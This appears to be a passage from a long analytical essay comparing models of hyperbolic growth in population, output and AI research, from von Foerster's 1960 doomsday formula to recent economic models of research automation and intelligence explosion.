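Kendiukhov (2020), in *A Finite-Time Technological Singularity Model With Artificial Intelligence Self-Improvement*, gives a simple example, with no population or economy in it. Let A be the level of AI and I the fixed intelligence of the human engineers who improve it. While humans do the work,

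dA/dt = kIA

and growth is exponential. When A reaches I, the AI takes over the engineering, and A replaces I in the equation:

dA/dt = kA²

Kendiukhov uses processor performance as a crude measure of A and assumes that it doubles every 18 months under human engineers. The growth rate at the handover is then 46% a year, and the blow-up follows 2.2 years later. The data up to the handover lie on a perfect exponential and can't be used to predict the blow-up. They would be the same if the AI's growth rate later rose only with the logarithm of A, in which case there would be no singularity.

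A defender of the one-process view can reply that no such handover exists. Engineers designed the first computers on paper, but by 2004, when Kurzweil contributed to Edge's *WHAT'S YOUR LAW?*, they were using computers to work out many of the design details. If machines take over gradually, growth should speed up gradually, and this should be visible in the record. Kendiukhov accepts that hyperbolic growth could begin before AI equals its engineers. Sandberg's point is therefore strongest for data from before computers, and weakens as machines do more of the research.

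### The same equation for machines and people

Many models of growth in complexity and growth in intelligence lead to a hyperbola, but this resemblance does little to show that they are one process. Solomonoff (1985) illustrates this in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, where he asks what would happen once machines could do the work of computer scientists.

Let C be the size of the computer science community, human and artificial, with C = 1 at the start. R is the yearly spending on AI, and x is the computing power that a dollar buys, also 1 at the start. Spending adds machines to the community, and the community makes computing cheaper:

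C' = Rx

x'/x = AC

Solomonoff assumed that computing power per dollar doubles every four years while C stays at 1, so A is (ln 2)/4, or about 0.173. Multiplying the lower equation by Rx gives Rx' = AC × Rx, and since Rx equals C', this is Rx' = ACC'. The right-hand side is the rate at which AC²/2 grows. Rx therefore starts at R and has increased by A(C² − 1)/2 by the time the community has reached size C. Since C' = Rx,

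C' = A(C² − 1)/2 + R

At R = 1, one year's spending would buy machines equal to the whole human community at the starting price, and the solution to the equation becomes infinite after 4.5 years. With R = 0.1 this takes 11.0 years, and with R = 0.01 it takes 21.4. Solomonoff's own figures are each about a tenth of a year longer. Spending a hundredth as much makes the time to the singularity less than five times as long, because most of the growth comes from cheaper computing.

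In Solomonoff's scenario, machines equal to the human community would cost $100 million in about 2025. With spending of $10 million a year, R is 0.1 and the equations reach infinity 11 years later. He took the infinity as a sign that the equations fail near that point, but thought the community would very likely grow at least a hundredfold by then.

When C is large, the constant terms hardly matter and C' is close to AC²/2. A population in Kremer's model also grows as its own square. Someone who saw only the two curves, without labels, could not tell which was which, but the processes behind them have little in common:

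| | Kremer's population | Solomonoff's research community |
|---|---|---|
| Growth equation | N' = [g/(1−α)]N² | C' ≈ (A/2)C² |
| What grows | people | human and artificial computer scientists |
| Why growth speeds up | more people invent more, and inventions feed more people | more researchers make computing cheaper, so a dollar buys more of them |
| Adding a trained researcher | about 20 years of childhood and schooling | building a machine and copying another's memory |
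| What would stop it | smaller families | an end to cheaper computing |

Growth depends on population in Kremer's model and on cheaper computing in Solomonoff's, so either could slow without affecting the other. The resemblance between them also doesn't show how fast either would grow. Yudkowsky describes the first nuclear reactor, in which each neutron led to an average of 1.0006 new ones. The number of neutrons doubled every two minutes because the reaction depended on a small share that uranium releases after a delay. If undelayed neutrons alone had produced the same multiplication, the number would still have grown exponentially, but it would have doubled every tenth of a second, about 1,200 times faster.

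Those who see one process can correctly reply that the table describes two versions of a single loop, in which researchers make discoveries that support more researchers. This shared loop explains why the equations match. But so general a description does not specify how fast the loop runs or what slows it, so it does not justify applying a forecast for one case to the other.

### Bureaucracies, crowds and simple methods

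Complexity seems able to grow without intelligence, which would mean that the two are not one process. A ministry that sets up a department to check another department's forms gains roles, levels and links but may solve no more problems than before. Yudkowsky similarly thinks that science "scales ludicrously poorly" with the number of scientists, and that a start-up of ten people often seems about as innovative as a corporation of ten thousand. These are impressions rather than measurements, and he says that the sociology of science is not his field.

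Evans and colleagues see bureaucracy as a form of intelligence. A Sumerian scribe who kept grain accounts did not understand what the system did for the economy, and the system was in practice more intelligent than the scribe. The example shows that a bureaucracy can solve problems that none of its members could, but not that every additional office helps. In Heylighen's theory, competition eliminates organisations that use more resources for the same result, so useless complexity should disappear in the long run. This is plausible for companies, but a ministry has no direct competitor and can stay inefficient for a very long time.

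Yudkowsky also discusses Garry Kasparov's 1999 chess game against a "World Team" over the internet. More than 50,000 people took part, and about 5,000 voted on a typical move. Kasparov won after 62 moves, so one brain beat thousands. But the team played far better than its best member could have alone, as one would expect from a collective brain. Kasparov had been reading the team's discussions, and Yudkowsky accepts that this substantially weakens the example.

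The game suggests that the quality of the links matters more than their number. The players could exchange only words, and the best of them could not copy their skill into the others. Solomonoff made the same point in an afterthought to his essay. He argued that two scientists working separately do about twice the work of one, but the parts of a large machine could share everything they know in full detail. He therefore expected a machine's scientific output to grow much faster than its size. Both sides can use this argument, since richer links make a group more intelligent, as the one-process view holds, but the richest links may exist only within a single mind.

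Simple methods can also produce intelligence, which is a problem for the one-process view. Natural selection works by mutation, recombination and the survival of whatever reproduces best. It has no foresight or model of the world, but it produced the human brain. Capability can also rise while computing power falls. The chess program Deep Rybka 3 reached a rating of 3,202 with roughly a fifth of the computing power of IBM's Deep Blue, which was rated about 2,700.

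The reply is that the complexity lies outside the method. Yudkowsky cites an estimate that between 10^30 and 10^40 organisms went through natural selection before humans evolved, and in Heylighen's terms each round of selection stored a little more information about what works. Chess programs improved especially quickly after programmers began to publish their code, so each small program depended on a network of people. Evans and colleagues make a similar point about language models, which developers train on the accumulated writing of human society.

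This reply is convincing about where capable systems come from, and it makes it hard to argue that intelligence is completely separate from social complexity. But where a system comes from does not determine how it develops later. A child learns language from a community and can still do work that nobody else there understands. A machine that learned from society could likewise begin to improve through its own feedback loop.

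### Predictions on which the two views differ

The views differ most clearly on what happens to existing trends when machines take over research. Yudkowsky recalls asking Kurzweil in 2001 why his chart of computing power continued on the same curve after $1,000 could buy a billion times the power of a human brain. Kurzweil answered that the trend would continue because of superintelligent machines. Yudkowsky thinks that the trend depends on the engineers, so faster engineers should produce a faster trend. If the first doubling took 18 months and each later one took half as long as the one before, a naive calculation would have computing power reach infinity within three years. He does not believe that figure but expects a sharp upward break. He also notes that Kurzweil was speaking off the cuff and may have changed his mind since.

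A break would count against a smooth law of accelerating returns, though not against every version of the one-process view. If Sandberg's missing feedback is real, growth should also outpace Kurzweil's curve, but gradually, as knowledge and spending rise. Yudkowsky's break should instead coincide with machines becoming able to improve their own thinking.

If instead nobody ever manages to build better minds, Heylighen and the theorists of the collective brain would still expect innovation to speed up as more people joined better networks. But Yudkowsky suspects that technology would then change roughly as much in the 21st century as it did in the 20th.

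The two views also differ on where growth should happen. If intelligence belongs to networks, improvements should appear in many places and spread quickly, so that no single group gets far ahead. Yudkowsky leans towards a local explosion, in which one project keeps a discovery to itself and its lead of a few days becomes impossible to overcome. He compares this to early humans pulling away from chimpanzees, who could not acquire human genes, whereas poor countries can catch up by importing knowledge. But he accepts that an intelligence explosion could be global if AI systems were similar enough to trade improvements. A local explosion would therefore be strong evidence for two processes, while a global one would fit both views.

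The number of minds is a poor test of whether the two kinds of growth are one process, because Yudkowsky's theory allows for well-coordinated groups. He pictures a fast AI as a civilisation in a box with a slow internet connection. A better test would be to cut a capable AI project off from outside ideas while leaving it all the computers it needed. The project should keep improving if the two processes are separate, at least until it needs new experiments, but should soon slow down if growth depends on the wider society.

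The two views also imply different limits on growth. If AI research is one more stage in the growth of complexity, the burden of knowledge and the difficulty of coordination should slow it as they slow human research, and each gain should require larger and more specialised teams of agents. If the feedback comes from redesigning minds, copying should remove most of the burden of knowledge, because developers have to train a skill only once. The limits would then be the difficulty of finding better designs, the supply of computers and the time that experiments take.

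## Whether history shows faster-than-exponential growth

Most of these theories rely on the claim that the growth of population, output or complexity kept speeding up in the past, for centuries or longer. The best-known forecast based on such a claim was for Friday 13 November 2026, when the population formula that von Foerster and colleagues published in 1960 reaches infinity. For the day before, the formula gives about 60 trillion people, or one for every 2.5 square metres of land. The United Nations' figure in October was about 8.3 billion (DeGeurin, 2026, *In 1960, scientists predicted the world would end on November 13, 2026*).

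Growth may still have been hyperbolic until something interrupted it. Whether it was depends on when the population diverged from the hyperbolic curve and how far back that curve fits the data.

### What happened to the 1960 forecast

The table compares the formula with the United Nations' present estimates, in billions of people:

| Year | 1960 formula | UN estimate | Actual population against the formula |
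|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 | 8% above |
| 1975 | 3.6 | 4.1 | 13% above |
| 2000 | 6.9 | 6.2 | 10% below |
| 2020 | 26.6 | 7.9 | 70% below |

In 1962 the public health expert Harold Dorn predicted that the forecast would prove unreliable in record time, according to a *Science* news report excerpted in Slashdot's *A 1960 Paper Published In Science Predicts World Will End Next Month* (2026). But it stayed within about 14% of the actual population until 2001. A conventional demographic projection was more accurate still. In 1958 the United Nations projected about 6.3 billion people for 2000, which was about 2% too high.

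*Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026* (Gibbs, 2026) quotes the historian Alan MacEachern, who thinks the formula's accuracy began to falter around 1993. The formula's total caught up with the actual population at about that time, but actual growth had already fallen below the formula's rate in the mid-1970s. The formula's growth rate is 0.99 divided by the number of years left before the predicted doomsday, which gives 1.5% in 1960, 1.9% in 1975 and 3.7% in 2000. Actual growth peaked at just over 2% in the 1960s and had fallen to about 1.3% by 2000. When the rates crossed, the population was so far ahead of the formula that the totals took another twenty years to cross.

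The mathematical biologist Joel Cohen told Gibbs that the exact day was a joke, since 13 November was von Foerster's birthday. The forecast is wrong even allowing for the formula's margin of error. If the singularity were in 2032, the latest date within that margin, the formula would still give more than 30 billion people today.

### Fewer births

In the first half of the 20th century and for some time afterward, medicine, sanitation and better food supplies cut death rates in much of the world while birth rates stayed high, so population growth sped up. Then parents began to have fewer children as more children survived, girls stayed in school longer, families moved to cities and contraception became widely available. The world average peaked at 5.3 births per woman in 1963 and had fallen to 2.2 by 2023, close to the 2.1 that keeps a population constant in the long run.

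*News just in* (Hart, 2026) gives the yearly birth rate as 32 per thousand people in 1960 and 16 now. At the 1960 rate, the population could not grow by more than 3.2% a year even if nobody died, and the formula's growth rate passes 3.2% in 1996. Falling death rates could not have kept the population on the curve after that unless birth rates had also risen above their 1960 level.

Early critics pointed out that a population cannot double in less than the nine months of a pregnancy. This rules out the infinite population that the formula predicts, but the formula's doubling time does not fall to nine months until 2025. Growth actually began to slow half a century earlier, when it was about 2% a year and well within what human biology allows.

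Hart's dates for each doubling show the same break. The population reached 1 billion in 1805, more than 300 years after it reached half a billion. It then took 121 years to reach 2 billion and another 48 to reach 4 billion, in 1974. Under the 1960 formula, growing from 4 to 8 billion should have taken 23 years, but it took 48. The growth rate rose before the late 1960s and has fallen since, so the two 48-year doublings reflect averages of a changing rate, not the constant rate of exponential growth.

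Cohen attributes the failure to von Foerster not allowing for people choosing to have fewer children. That is true of the equation, but the article itself called for roughly the fall in births that has since happened. That fall came mostly from the decisions of individual couples, without a "peoplo-stat". Rocha makes a similar defence against the economist Javier Birchenall, whose *Demographic "doomsday" misses the mark* (2026) appeared in *Science* a month before the date. In a passage quoted by Slashdot, Birchenall calls the equation's failure a cautionary tale about "extrapolating from historically exceptional circumstances". Von Foerster and his colleagues believed they were extending a two-thousand-year-old trend, so this criticism, which differs from Cohen's, holds only if the growth they saw was much more recent.

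### Hyperbolic growth since about 1700

Yakovenko re-examined the trend with estimates from 10,000 BC to 2023 and found that it was indeed recent. He mainly used a graph of 1/N, the inverse of the population, against time. If N = C/(t* − t), where C is a constant and t* is the singularity date, then 1/N = (t* − t)/C. Hyperbolic growth therefore appears as a straight line that reaches zero at t*, while exponential growth appears as a curve that flattens out and never reaches zero.

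The graph is close to a straight line from about 1800 to 2000 and points to 2030. Before 1700 it follows a much shallower line. To describe both periods, Yakovenko uses his logistic equation with a plus sign in place of the minus:

N' = N/T + N²/C

He derives it from the same kind of feedback between population and technology as in Taagepera's 1976 model. A single pair of constants fits the data up to about 1700, but the next three centuries need different ones:

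| Period | Curve | Singularity date | Population in 2023 if the curve had continued |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 to 3000 BC | exponential | none | 0.26 billion |
| 3000 BC to 1700 | exponential, becoming hyperbolic | 3130 | 0.80 billion |
| 1700 to 2000 | hyperbolic | 2030 | 37 billion |
| since 2000 | slowing towards a peak | none | 8.0 billion |

Yakovenko's constants imply that the growth rate rose only 2.5 times between 10,000 BC and the 1690s, from 0.036% to 0.089% a year. It then rose more than fourfold when the regime changed in about 1693, which also made the projected singularity 1,100 years earlier. Someone who had fitted the curve perfectly in 1690 would have forecast a singularity in the fourth millennium. Even a curve that fits thousands of years of data well can give a date that is far off if the constants later change.

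Yakovenko attributes the change to the industrial revolution and fossil fuels. From 1700 to 2000, carbon dioxide in the atmosphere rose almost linearly with population, by 17.7 parts per million for each extra billion people. This match over the whole period is weak evidence about 1700, when hardly any country burned much coal. China's population roughly doubled in the 18th century without steam power, helped by new land and crops from the Americas such as maize and sweet potatoes.

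Naudé (2026), in *The Industrial Revolution Reconsidered*, arrives at the same year from figures for world output. He looked for the level of output above which the figures best fit a power law, and found it at $871 billion, the estimate for 1700. This result is less independent than it seems, because most of the output figures before 1820 depend on population estimates. Those figures also exist for only a few scattered years, so the method could select 1700 but not 1680 or 1740.

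### A peak in 2030

For the years since 2000, Yakovenko replaces the time left until the singularity, t* − t, with √((t* − t)² + τ²), where τ is 32 years. This expression never falls below 32 years, so the population peaks at 8.23 billion in 2030 instead of becoming infinite. Long before 2030, τ makes almost no difference.

The curve's peak is already in doubt. DeGeurin reports a population of 8.3 billion, which is above the peak, although Yakovenko fitted the curve to World Bank figures, which run slightly lower than the United Nations'. The curve also implies that the population is now growing by less than 0.4% a year, about half the United Nations' estimate. After 2030 the fall mirrors the rise, which would leave 5.8 billion people in 2062. The population would then be shrinking by 1.6% a year, so deaths would have to exceed births by 16 per thousand people, a gap as large as today's birth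 rate. Hart gives the usual expectation, a peak of about 10.3 billion towards the end of the century.

Yakovenko rejects Kapitza's formula because it requires the yearly increase to peak on the critical date. The increase had already begun to fall by the time Kapitza last revised that date, to 2000, whereas the straight line puts it at 2030. The objection is fair, but Yakovenko's own formula has a similar weakness. The data show that growth is slowing, but the symmetrical fall after 2030 comes from the formula's square root.

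### Kremer's regression

Kremer's 1993 paper contains the standard statistical test of hyperbolic growth. If growth is hyperbolic, the growth rate is proportional to the population, so a graph of one against the other should be a straight line through zero. Kremer divided the time from 1 million BC to 1990 into 37 intervals and compared the growth rate in each with the population at its start. The best line was

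growth rate (% a year) = −0.002 + 0.524 × population (billions)

The slope has a standard error of 0.026, and the line accounts for 92% of the variation in growth rates. The constant is very close to zero, as the theory predicts. The slope also agrees with the 1960 formula, which implies a slope of about 0.56.

This support is weaker than it looks, because most of the intervals contribute little to it. Until about 1500 the population was below half a billion and growth was close to zero, so those points cluster in one corner of the graph. The few points from the last three centuries determine the slope. On Yakovenko's figures, the slope before 1700 was only about 0.09.

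A regression of this kind also cannot distinguish a steady rise in the growth rate from a single jump. Suppose the population grew at 0.05% a year until 1700 and at 1% a year after that. Growth would be exponential in both periods, yet the regression would show a strong link between growth rate and population size, because all the fast growth happened when the population was already large.

Kremer's regression line has failed to predict population growth since he fitted it. For 8.3 billion people, it predicts growth of 4.3% a year, about five times the actual rate. Kremer expected the relationship to end once incomes rose above subsistence, so this failure does not refute his theory of earlier growth, but it does mean that the regression cannot forecast population.

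### Steps or a single curve

The economist Robin Hanson proposed that the growth rate rose in steps. In *Long-Term Growth as a Sequence of Exponential Modes* (2000), he fitted estimates of world output over the last two million years with a combination of three exponentials, for hunting, farming and industry. Output doubled about every 250,000 years among hunters and every 900 years among farmers, and Hanson later estimated a doubling time of about 15 years for industry. The combination fitted the data better than a hyperbola.

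Part of that advantage comes from flexibility, since each mode has its own growth rate and starting level. The two-million-year data series is also less reliable than its length suggests. It comes from the economist Bradford DeLong, who had no direct evidence of prehistoric incomes and estimated them from population growth.

Growth in steps can resemble hyperbolic growth. Hanson found that each completed mode of growth multiplied output by a few hundred, which takes about eight doublings, and that each new mode grew roughly a hundred times faster than the last. If the industrial mode also lasted for eight doublings, at 15 years each, it would take 120 years. If the pattern continued, the next mode would last little more than a year and the one after that less than a week, so infinitely many modes would fit into a finite time. Hanson concluded only that another mode might begin within a century.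 The pattern is based on two transitions, from hunting to farming and from farming to industry, so it gives little reason to expect a third.

David Roodman, then a researcher at the foundation Open Philanthropy, by contrast tried to explain the whole record with one law in *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020). In his model, random shocks constantly push output up or down, and each shock changes the starting point for later growth, so an early run of good luck can bring a take-off forward by centuries. Most curve-fitting instead treats wars and plagues as temporary deviations from a fixed path.

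He fitted the model to estimates of world output since 10,000 BC. Each doubling of output raised the expected growth rate by about 46%, which corresponds to an ε of 0.55 in the basic growth law. Bellina and colleagues found almost the same value by a simpler method. In their fit to world output since AD 700, output rises as the inverse square of the time left, so ε is 0.5.

Roodman's median date for the singularity was 2047, which depends heavily on the assumption that the size of the economy alone determines its expected growth. The time to blow-up is 1/(ε × growth rate), so with ε at 0.55, a singularity 28 years after 2019 requires a growth rate of about 6.5%. The world economy was actually growing at about 3%, which would put the date near 2080, if growth were speeding up at all. Roodman himself saw that the industrial revolution was faster than his model predicted and that growth since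 about 1970 has been slower.

Random shocks let a single growth law fit an uneven record, but they also make the law harder to refute, because a sudden take-off counts as a good shock and half a century of slower growth as a series of bad ones. When the errors have the same sign for decades, a change in the law is the more natural explanation.

### How much depends on guesses

All of these fits use estimates of ancient population or output. Ben Garfinkel, a researcher in AI governance, examined the sources of these estimates in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020). As far as he could tell, Kremer's figures for 10,000 BC to 400 BC come from a single speculative paragraph in an older book. Later data sets reuse many of the same sources, so agreement among them is weak evidence that they are accurate.

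Garfinkel also compared growth patterns in several data sets, including recent archaeological ones that economists had not used before. He found very little support for hyperbolic growth before the industrial revolution, and the best-supported data sets gave weak evidence against it. Growth certainly sped up in the centuries around the industrial revolution, but a single transition from slow to fast growth explains this at least as well as hyperbolic growth since the beginning of agriculture. He concluded that nobody knows much about growth rates before modern times.

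Defenders of hyperbolic growth can reply that poor data are no better at establishing a single transition than at establishing a hyperbola. They can also point to Kremer's comparison of five isolated regions, which does not rely on these data. And some models that blow up do not predict steady acceleration. The TAP equation, for example, produces a plateau of almost any length and then a sudden rise, so its supporters would expect a flat record before 1700.

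If the curve is flat until shortly before the rise, the thousands of years of data before 1700 no longer support the model, and any evidence for a blow-up has to come from the last three centuries.

### Social complexity in the Seshat databank

Population and output are only substitutes for complexity. Seshat, a databank in which historians and archaeologists record the features of past societies, measures it more directly. Turchin, Currie and colleagues (2018), in *Quantitative historical analysis uncovers a single dimension of complexity that structures global variation in human social organization*, used it to study 414 societies from 30 regions over the last 10,000 years. They grouped 51 variables into nine measures:

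- the population, the area of the territory and the size of the largest settlement
- the number of levels of authority, and features of government such as professional officials and courts
- infrastructure, writing, kinds of texts and forms of money

They then used principal component analysis to find the weighted average of the nine measures that captures as much as possible of the difference between societies. This average accounted for about three quarters of the variation. A society with a large population nearly always also had more levels of authority, more writing and more developed money. This supports representing complexity by a single number, as the models in this field do, and suggests that for societies before industrialisation the choice between these measures matters less than one might expect.

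*The characteristic time scale of cultural evolution* (Wand and Hoyer, 2024) used Seshat to study how this number changes over time. Complexity began to rise at very different dates in different regions, so Wand and Hoyer shifted the histories of 23 regions to line them up. A single S-curve then fitted all of them reasonably well and predicted regions left out of the fit. The steep part of the curve lasted about 2,500 years. Growth within a region is less smooth than the average curve. *Tempo and Mode in Cultural Macroevolution* (Turchin and Gavrilets, 2021) found long periods of little change between short bursts of rapid growth.

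None of this resembles a blow-up, but the scale would have shown one only in part. It uses the logarithm of population and territory, and hyperbolic growth would still bend upwards on a logarithmic scale, whereas the Seshat curve levels off. But most of the other measures record whether a society had certain things, such as coins, courts, bridges or written laws. Once a society has everything on the list, its score on these measures cannot rise, even if it goes on to develop thousands of new occupations, so part of the levelling-off comes from the list.

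The data also end at about the time of industrialisation, just as growth in population and output became fastest. But they show that for most of recorded history, the complexity of states and institutions did not keep accelerating, even as large empires formed. They do not support Modis's claim that complexity reached its midpoint around 1990 or 2015, because the steep part of the S-curve in the older centres of civilisation ended long before the steam engine.

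### Curves the record excludes, and curves it cannot separate

Human population cannot have grown at a single exponential rate throughout history, even allowing for large errors in the ancient estimates. At Yakovenko's earliest growth rate, only 0.036% a year, a population of two in about 51,000 BC would have reached his estimate of 4.5 million by 10,000 BC. But modern humans have existed for roughly 300,000 years, so average growth must have been far slower before farming than after it. It must also have been far slower before 1700 than since.

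A logistic curve with a fixed ceiling also fails, because it always falls below the exponential it starts from, while the population rose above that exponential. An unbroken hyperbola fits neither the last fifty years nor the distant past. The hyperbola that fits 1700 to 2000 gives about 22 million people in 10,000 BC, five times Yakovenko's figure.

The evidence from the beginning of farming to 1700 is too weak to show whether population grew exponentially or faster. An exponential curve from 4.5 million people in 10,000 BC to 580 million in 1693 gives 290 million in AD 1, which is within the range of 150 to 300 million that historians have proposed. The exponential differs most from Yakovenko's accelerating curve before AD 1. For 3000 BC, the exponential gives about 83 million people and Yakovenko's curve about 49 million, but no society had yet taken a census that could show which is closer.

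After 1700 the population figures are much better and growth clearly sped up, but the period of hyperbolic growth was short. Between 1693 and 1974 the population grew from 0.58 to 4 billion, fewer than three doublings, which is too few to determine the shape of the curve. Johansen and Sornette tried singularity dates of 2030, 2040 and 2050 on data up to 2000, and all three fitted well with slightly different exponents (0.88, 1.01 and 1.14). Yakovenko says that data since 2000 rule out the two later dates, but this depends on his formula for the slowdown.

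A double exponential, which has no singularity, also fits the same three centuries. On the hyperbola that ends in 2030, the growth rate rises from 0.36% in 1750 to 1.25% in 1950, and the population grows 3.5-fold. If the growth rate rose exponentially between the same two values, as it does on a double exponential, the population would grow 4.2-fold. Published estimates of the population in 1750 range from about 630 to 960 million, a proportionally wider gap than the one between the two curves.

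## Whether the feedback is strong enough for a blow-up

A double exponential fits the last three centuries of growth about as well as a hyperbola, so the shape of that growth cannot show whether a singularity lies ahead. Economists have therefore tried to measure the feedback itself, meaning how much more research people do as knowledge grows and how much new knowledge that research produces.

### The knowledge equation

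Most of this work starts from the research equation that Kremer took from Charles Jones, here with different symbols:

A' = δL^λ A^φ

A is the stock of knowledge (usually measured by productivity), L is the number of researchers, and δ is a constant. The exponent λ is 1 if doubling the number of researchers doubles the number of discoveries, and lower if researchers partly duplicate one another's work. The returns to knowledge, φ, are positive if past discoveries make new ones easier, and negative if they make them harder.

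As in Kremer's case, a blow-up needs φ above 1 if the number of researchers is fixed, but better technology may also pay for more researchers. If L = cA^γ, where c is a constant, the equation becomes

A' = δc^λ A^(φ + λγ)

and a blow-up needs only φ + λγ above 1.

Suppose that λ is 1, φ is −1 and knowledge grows at 2% a year at first. The growth rate, A'/A, is then proportional to L/A², so each doubling of knowledge cuts one researcher's contribution to growth to a quarter. The outcome depends on how fast the number of researchers rises:

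| | γ = 1.5 | γ = 2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| φ + λγ | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Time for knowledge to quadruple | 100 years | 50 years |
| Researchers by then | 8 times as many | 32 times as many |
| Contribution of each researcher | 1/16 | 1/16 |
| Growth rate by then | 1% | 4% |
| Afterwards | growth keeps slowing | infinite 50 years later |

Ideas become harder to find at the same pace in both columns, yet one of them ends in a singularity.

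Knowledge may have no feedback on the number of researchers, L. If L grows by n per cent a year for outside reasons, such as population growth, and φ is below 1, the growth rate of knowledge settles at λn/(1 − φ) per cent a year. Economists estimate φ by fitting this formula to past growth.

### How fast research productivity has fallen

*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) measures research productivity as the growth rate of an outcome, such as crop yields, divided by the number of researchers working on it. It estimates that number by dividing research spending by the pay of skilled workers. Doubling the number of transistors on a chip every two years now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. According to a summary by Chicago Booth, the University of Chicago's business school, the number of researchers had to rise almost 24-fold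 to keep up progress in corn and soybeans, six- to tenfold in cotton and wheat, and almost 16-fold in health, where life expectancy has risen by about two years per decade since 1950. Across the US economy, research productivity fell by roughly 4 to 5% a year between 1930 and 2015.

These declines imply very different values of φ. If λ is 1 and growth is steady, 1 − φ equals the growth rate of researchers divided by the growth rate of knowledge. For chips, the number of researchers rose 18-fold over 43 years, or 6.7% a year, while density grew by about 35% a year. The ratio is 0.2, so φ is about 0.8. For the whole economy, Bloom and colleagues' figures give a φ of about −2. Keeping growth steady therefore takes about 14% more researchers for each doubling of chip density, but eight times as many for each doubling of the economy's productivity. Research productivity in chips still fell far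 because density doubled more than twenty times.

A blow-up therefore needs γ above 0.2 for chips and above 3 for the economy. These thresholds are the historical ratios of researcher growth to knowledge growth. They stay the same if λ is below 1, because a lower λ also raises the estimate of φ. Past growth in the number of researchers was just enough to keep progress steady, and some of it came from a larger population and longer schooling rather than from better technology, so the feedback alone was probably too weak for a blow-up. Anyone who expects one needs a reason to think research will respond more strongly to knowledge in future.

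### Evidence from patents

Bloom and colleagues' economy-wide estimate assumes that productivity grows at the same rate as ideas. Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026), in *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*, examined the step from research to ideas separately from the step from ideas to growth, using Census records and patents for US companies from 1977 to 2021. They found that patents per inflation-adjusted dollar of research spending had risen. In the late 1970s, a company that doubled its research spending obtained about 20% more patents, and by the 2010s about 39% more. However, patents per dollar fell among publicly listed companies, which many earlier studies relied on.

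The link between a company's patents and its growth in sales per worker had not weakened either. Instead, the growth that remained after Fort and colleagues allowed for patents had fallen. An article in Asterisk argues that the obstacle is therefore the market, where innovative companies struggle to sell new technology and gain market share. The Economic Innovation Group, a US think tank, says that large numbers of AI researchers could remove the main constraint if it is falling output per researcher, but would help much less if it lies elsewhere.

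The two groups' results conflict less than they seem to, because the groups measure different things. Patents per dollar correspond to A'/L, the number of new ideas per researcher, while Bloom and colleagues divide that number by the existing stock of knowledge. If λ is 1, A'/L is proportional to A^φ, so a rise in patents per dollar implies only that φ is above 0. This contradicts an estimate of −2 but does not support a φ above 1, which would require patents per researcher to rise faster than the total stock of patents.

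A φ of 0.5, for example, would lower the threshold for γ from 3 to 0.5. But if new ideas now add less to output, the added output funds less new research, so γ may be lower too. Patents also cover only some of the ideas that matter for growth, as Fort and colleagues acknowledge.

### What automation changes

Machines that do research could raise γ, because a richer economy can build more machines much faster than it can raise and train more people. Aghion and colleagues model this by replacing researchers with capital, K, and show that the result depends on which work the machines take over.

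If machines make all goods but technology improves at a fixed rate, output is Y = AK. The economy's growth rate then rises exponentially, along with A, but never becomes infinite.

If machines do all the research while people still make the goods, then A' = KA^φ. Investment is a fixed share of output, so K' is proportional to A. Dividing one equation by the other shows that K ends up proportional to A^(1 − φ/2), and therefore

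A' ∝ A^(1 + φ/2)

This blows up for any φ above 0.

If machines do both, K' is proportional to AK, and the same steps give K ∝ A^(2 − φ) and A' ∝ A². The exponent φ has dropped out. Even with φ at −2, growth would be hyperbolic, because the stock of machines would grow as the fourth power of knowledge. (This ignores wear and tear on the machines.)

Full automation is not always necessary. Suppose that machines do a share a of the work in making goods and a share b of the work in research, and that plenty of one input can always make up for a shortage of another. If output is proportional to A for given inputs, the condition for a blow-up is

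φ + b/(1 − a) > 1

With φ at 0.5, automating half of each kind of work is more than enough. With φ at −2, b/(1 − a) has to exceed 3. If the two shares are equal, each has to be above 75%, but a higher share in one kind of work can make up for a lower share in the other. If both were 42%, capital's recent share of US business income, b/(1 − a) would be only 0.72. The economist Philip Trammell found and corrected an error in the original proof of this result.

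### How one slow task holds back the rest

The condition above depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one kind of work can replace another. If the elasticity is 1 or above, an unlimited supply of some inputs can make output unlimited. If it is below 1, which Aghion and colleagues consider the natural case, every task is essential, so partial automation cannot produce a blow-up.

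With an elasticity of one half, the arithmetic is simple. Let s be the share of today's costs that goes to tasks machines will take over, and m the factor by which they increase the output of those tasks. If nothing else changes, total output is multiplied by

1 / (s/m + 1 − s)

| Share of costs automated | m = 10 | m = 100 | m infinite |
|---|---|---|---|
| One third | 1.43 | 1.49 | 1.5 |
| 90% | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
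| 99% | 9.2 | 50 | 100 |

In *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, Jones and Tonetti (2026) apply this reasoning to the US economy. Software is about 2% of output, so unlimited free software would raise output by about 2%. If machines did all the work a person can do at a computer, roughly a third of the economy, output would rise by half. At their preferred elasticity of 0.3, the increase would be less than 20%.

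These figures don't account for people moving to other work when machines take over their tasks. If 90% of a laboratory's staff moved to the one task machines could not do, ten times as many people would work on it, and the laboratory's output could rise a hundredfold instead of tenfold. Output would still have a limit, and further growth would depend on how fast people get better at that task.

Growth can continue despite a bottleneck. Aghion and colleagues show that if machines take over a constant percentage of the remaining tasks each year, people work on fewer and fewer tasks and growth settles at a steady exponential rate. Jones (2026) argues in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that growth speeds up noticeably only once machines have taken over the vast majority of such tasks. For example, computers invert matrices almost instantly, but people still decide which matrix to invert.

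Some bottlenecks would remain even if machines did everything. Computers became about 10^11 times faster between the Second World War and 2016, but the laws of thermodynamics limit power stations to modest gains in efficiency. Good discoveries may also run out. Aghion and colleagues write that a machine might be better at finding them but would not change what there is to find.

### How close the US economy is to the threshold

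Jones and Tonetti put these forces into one model and estimated its constants from US data since 1950. They use λ = 1 and φ = −2, so growth blows up only if research spending grows faster than the cube of knowledge. Their main case assumes that people's share of tasks shrinks towards zero but never reaches it.

If machines keep improving as they have across American business, γ is about 2.85, just below the threshold of 3, and growth rises only from 2% to 2.5% a year by 2075. If machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, γ is about 6.2. Growth then passes 6% by 2030, and income becomes infinite around 2060 unless some essential tasks always require people.

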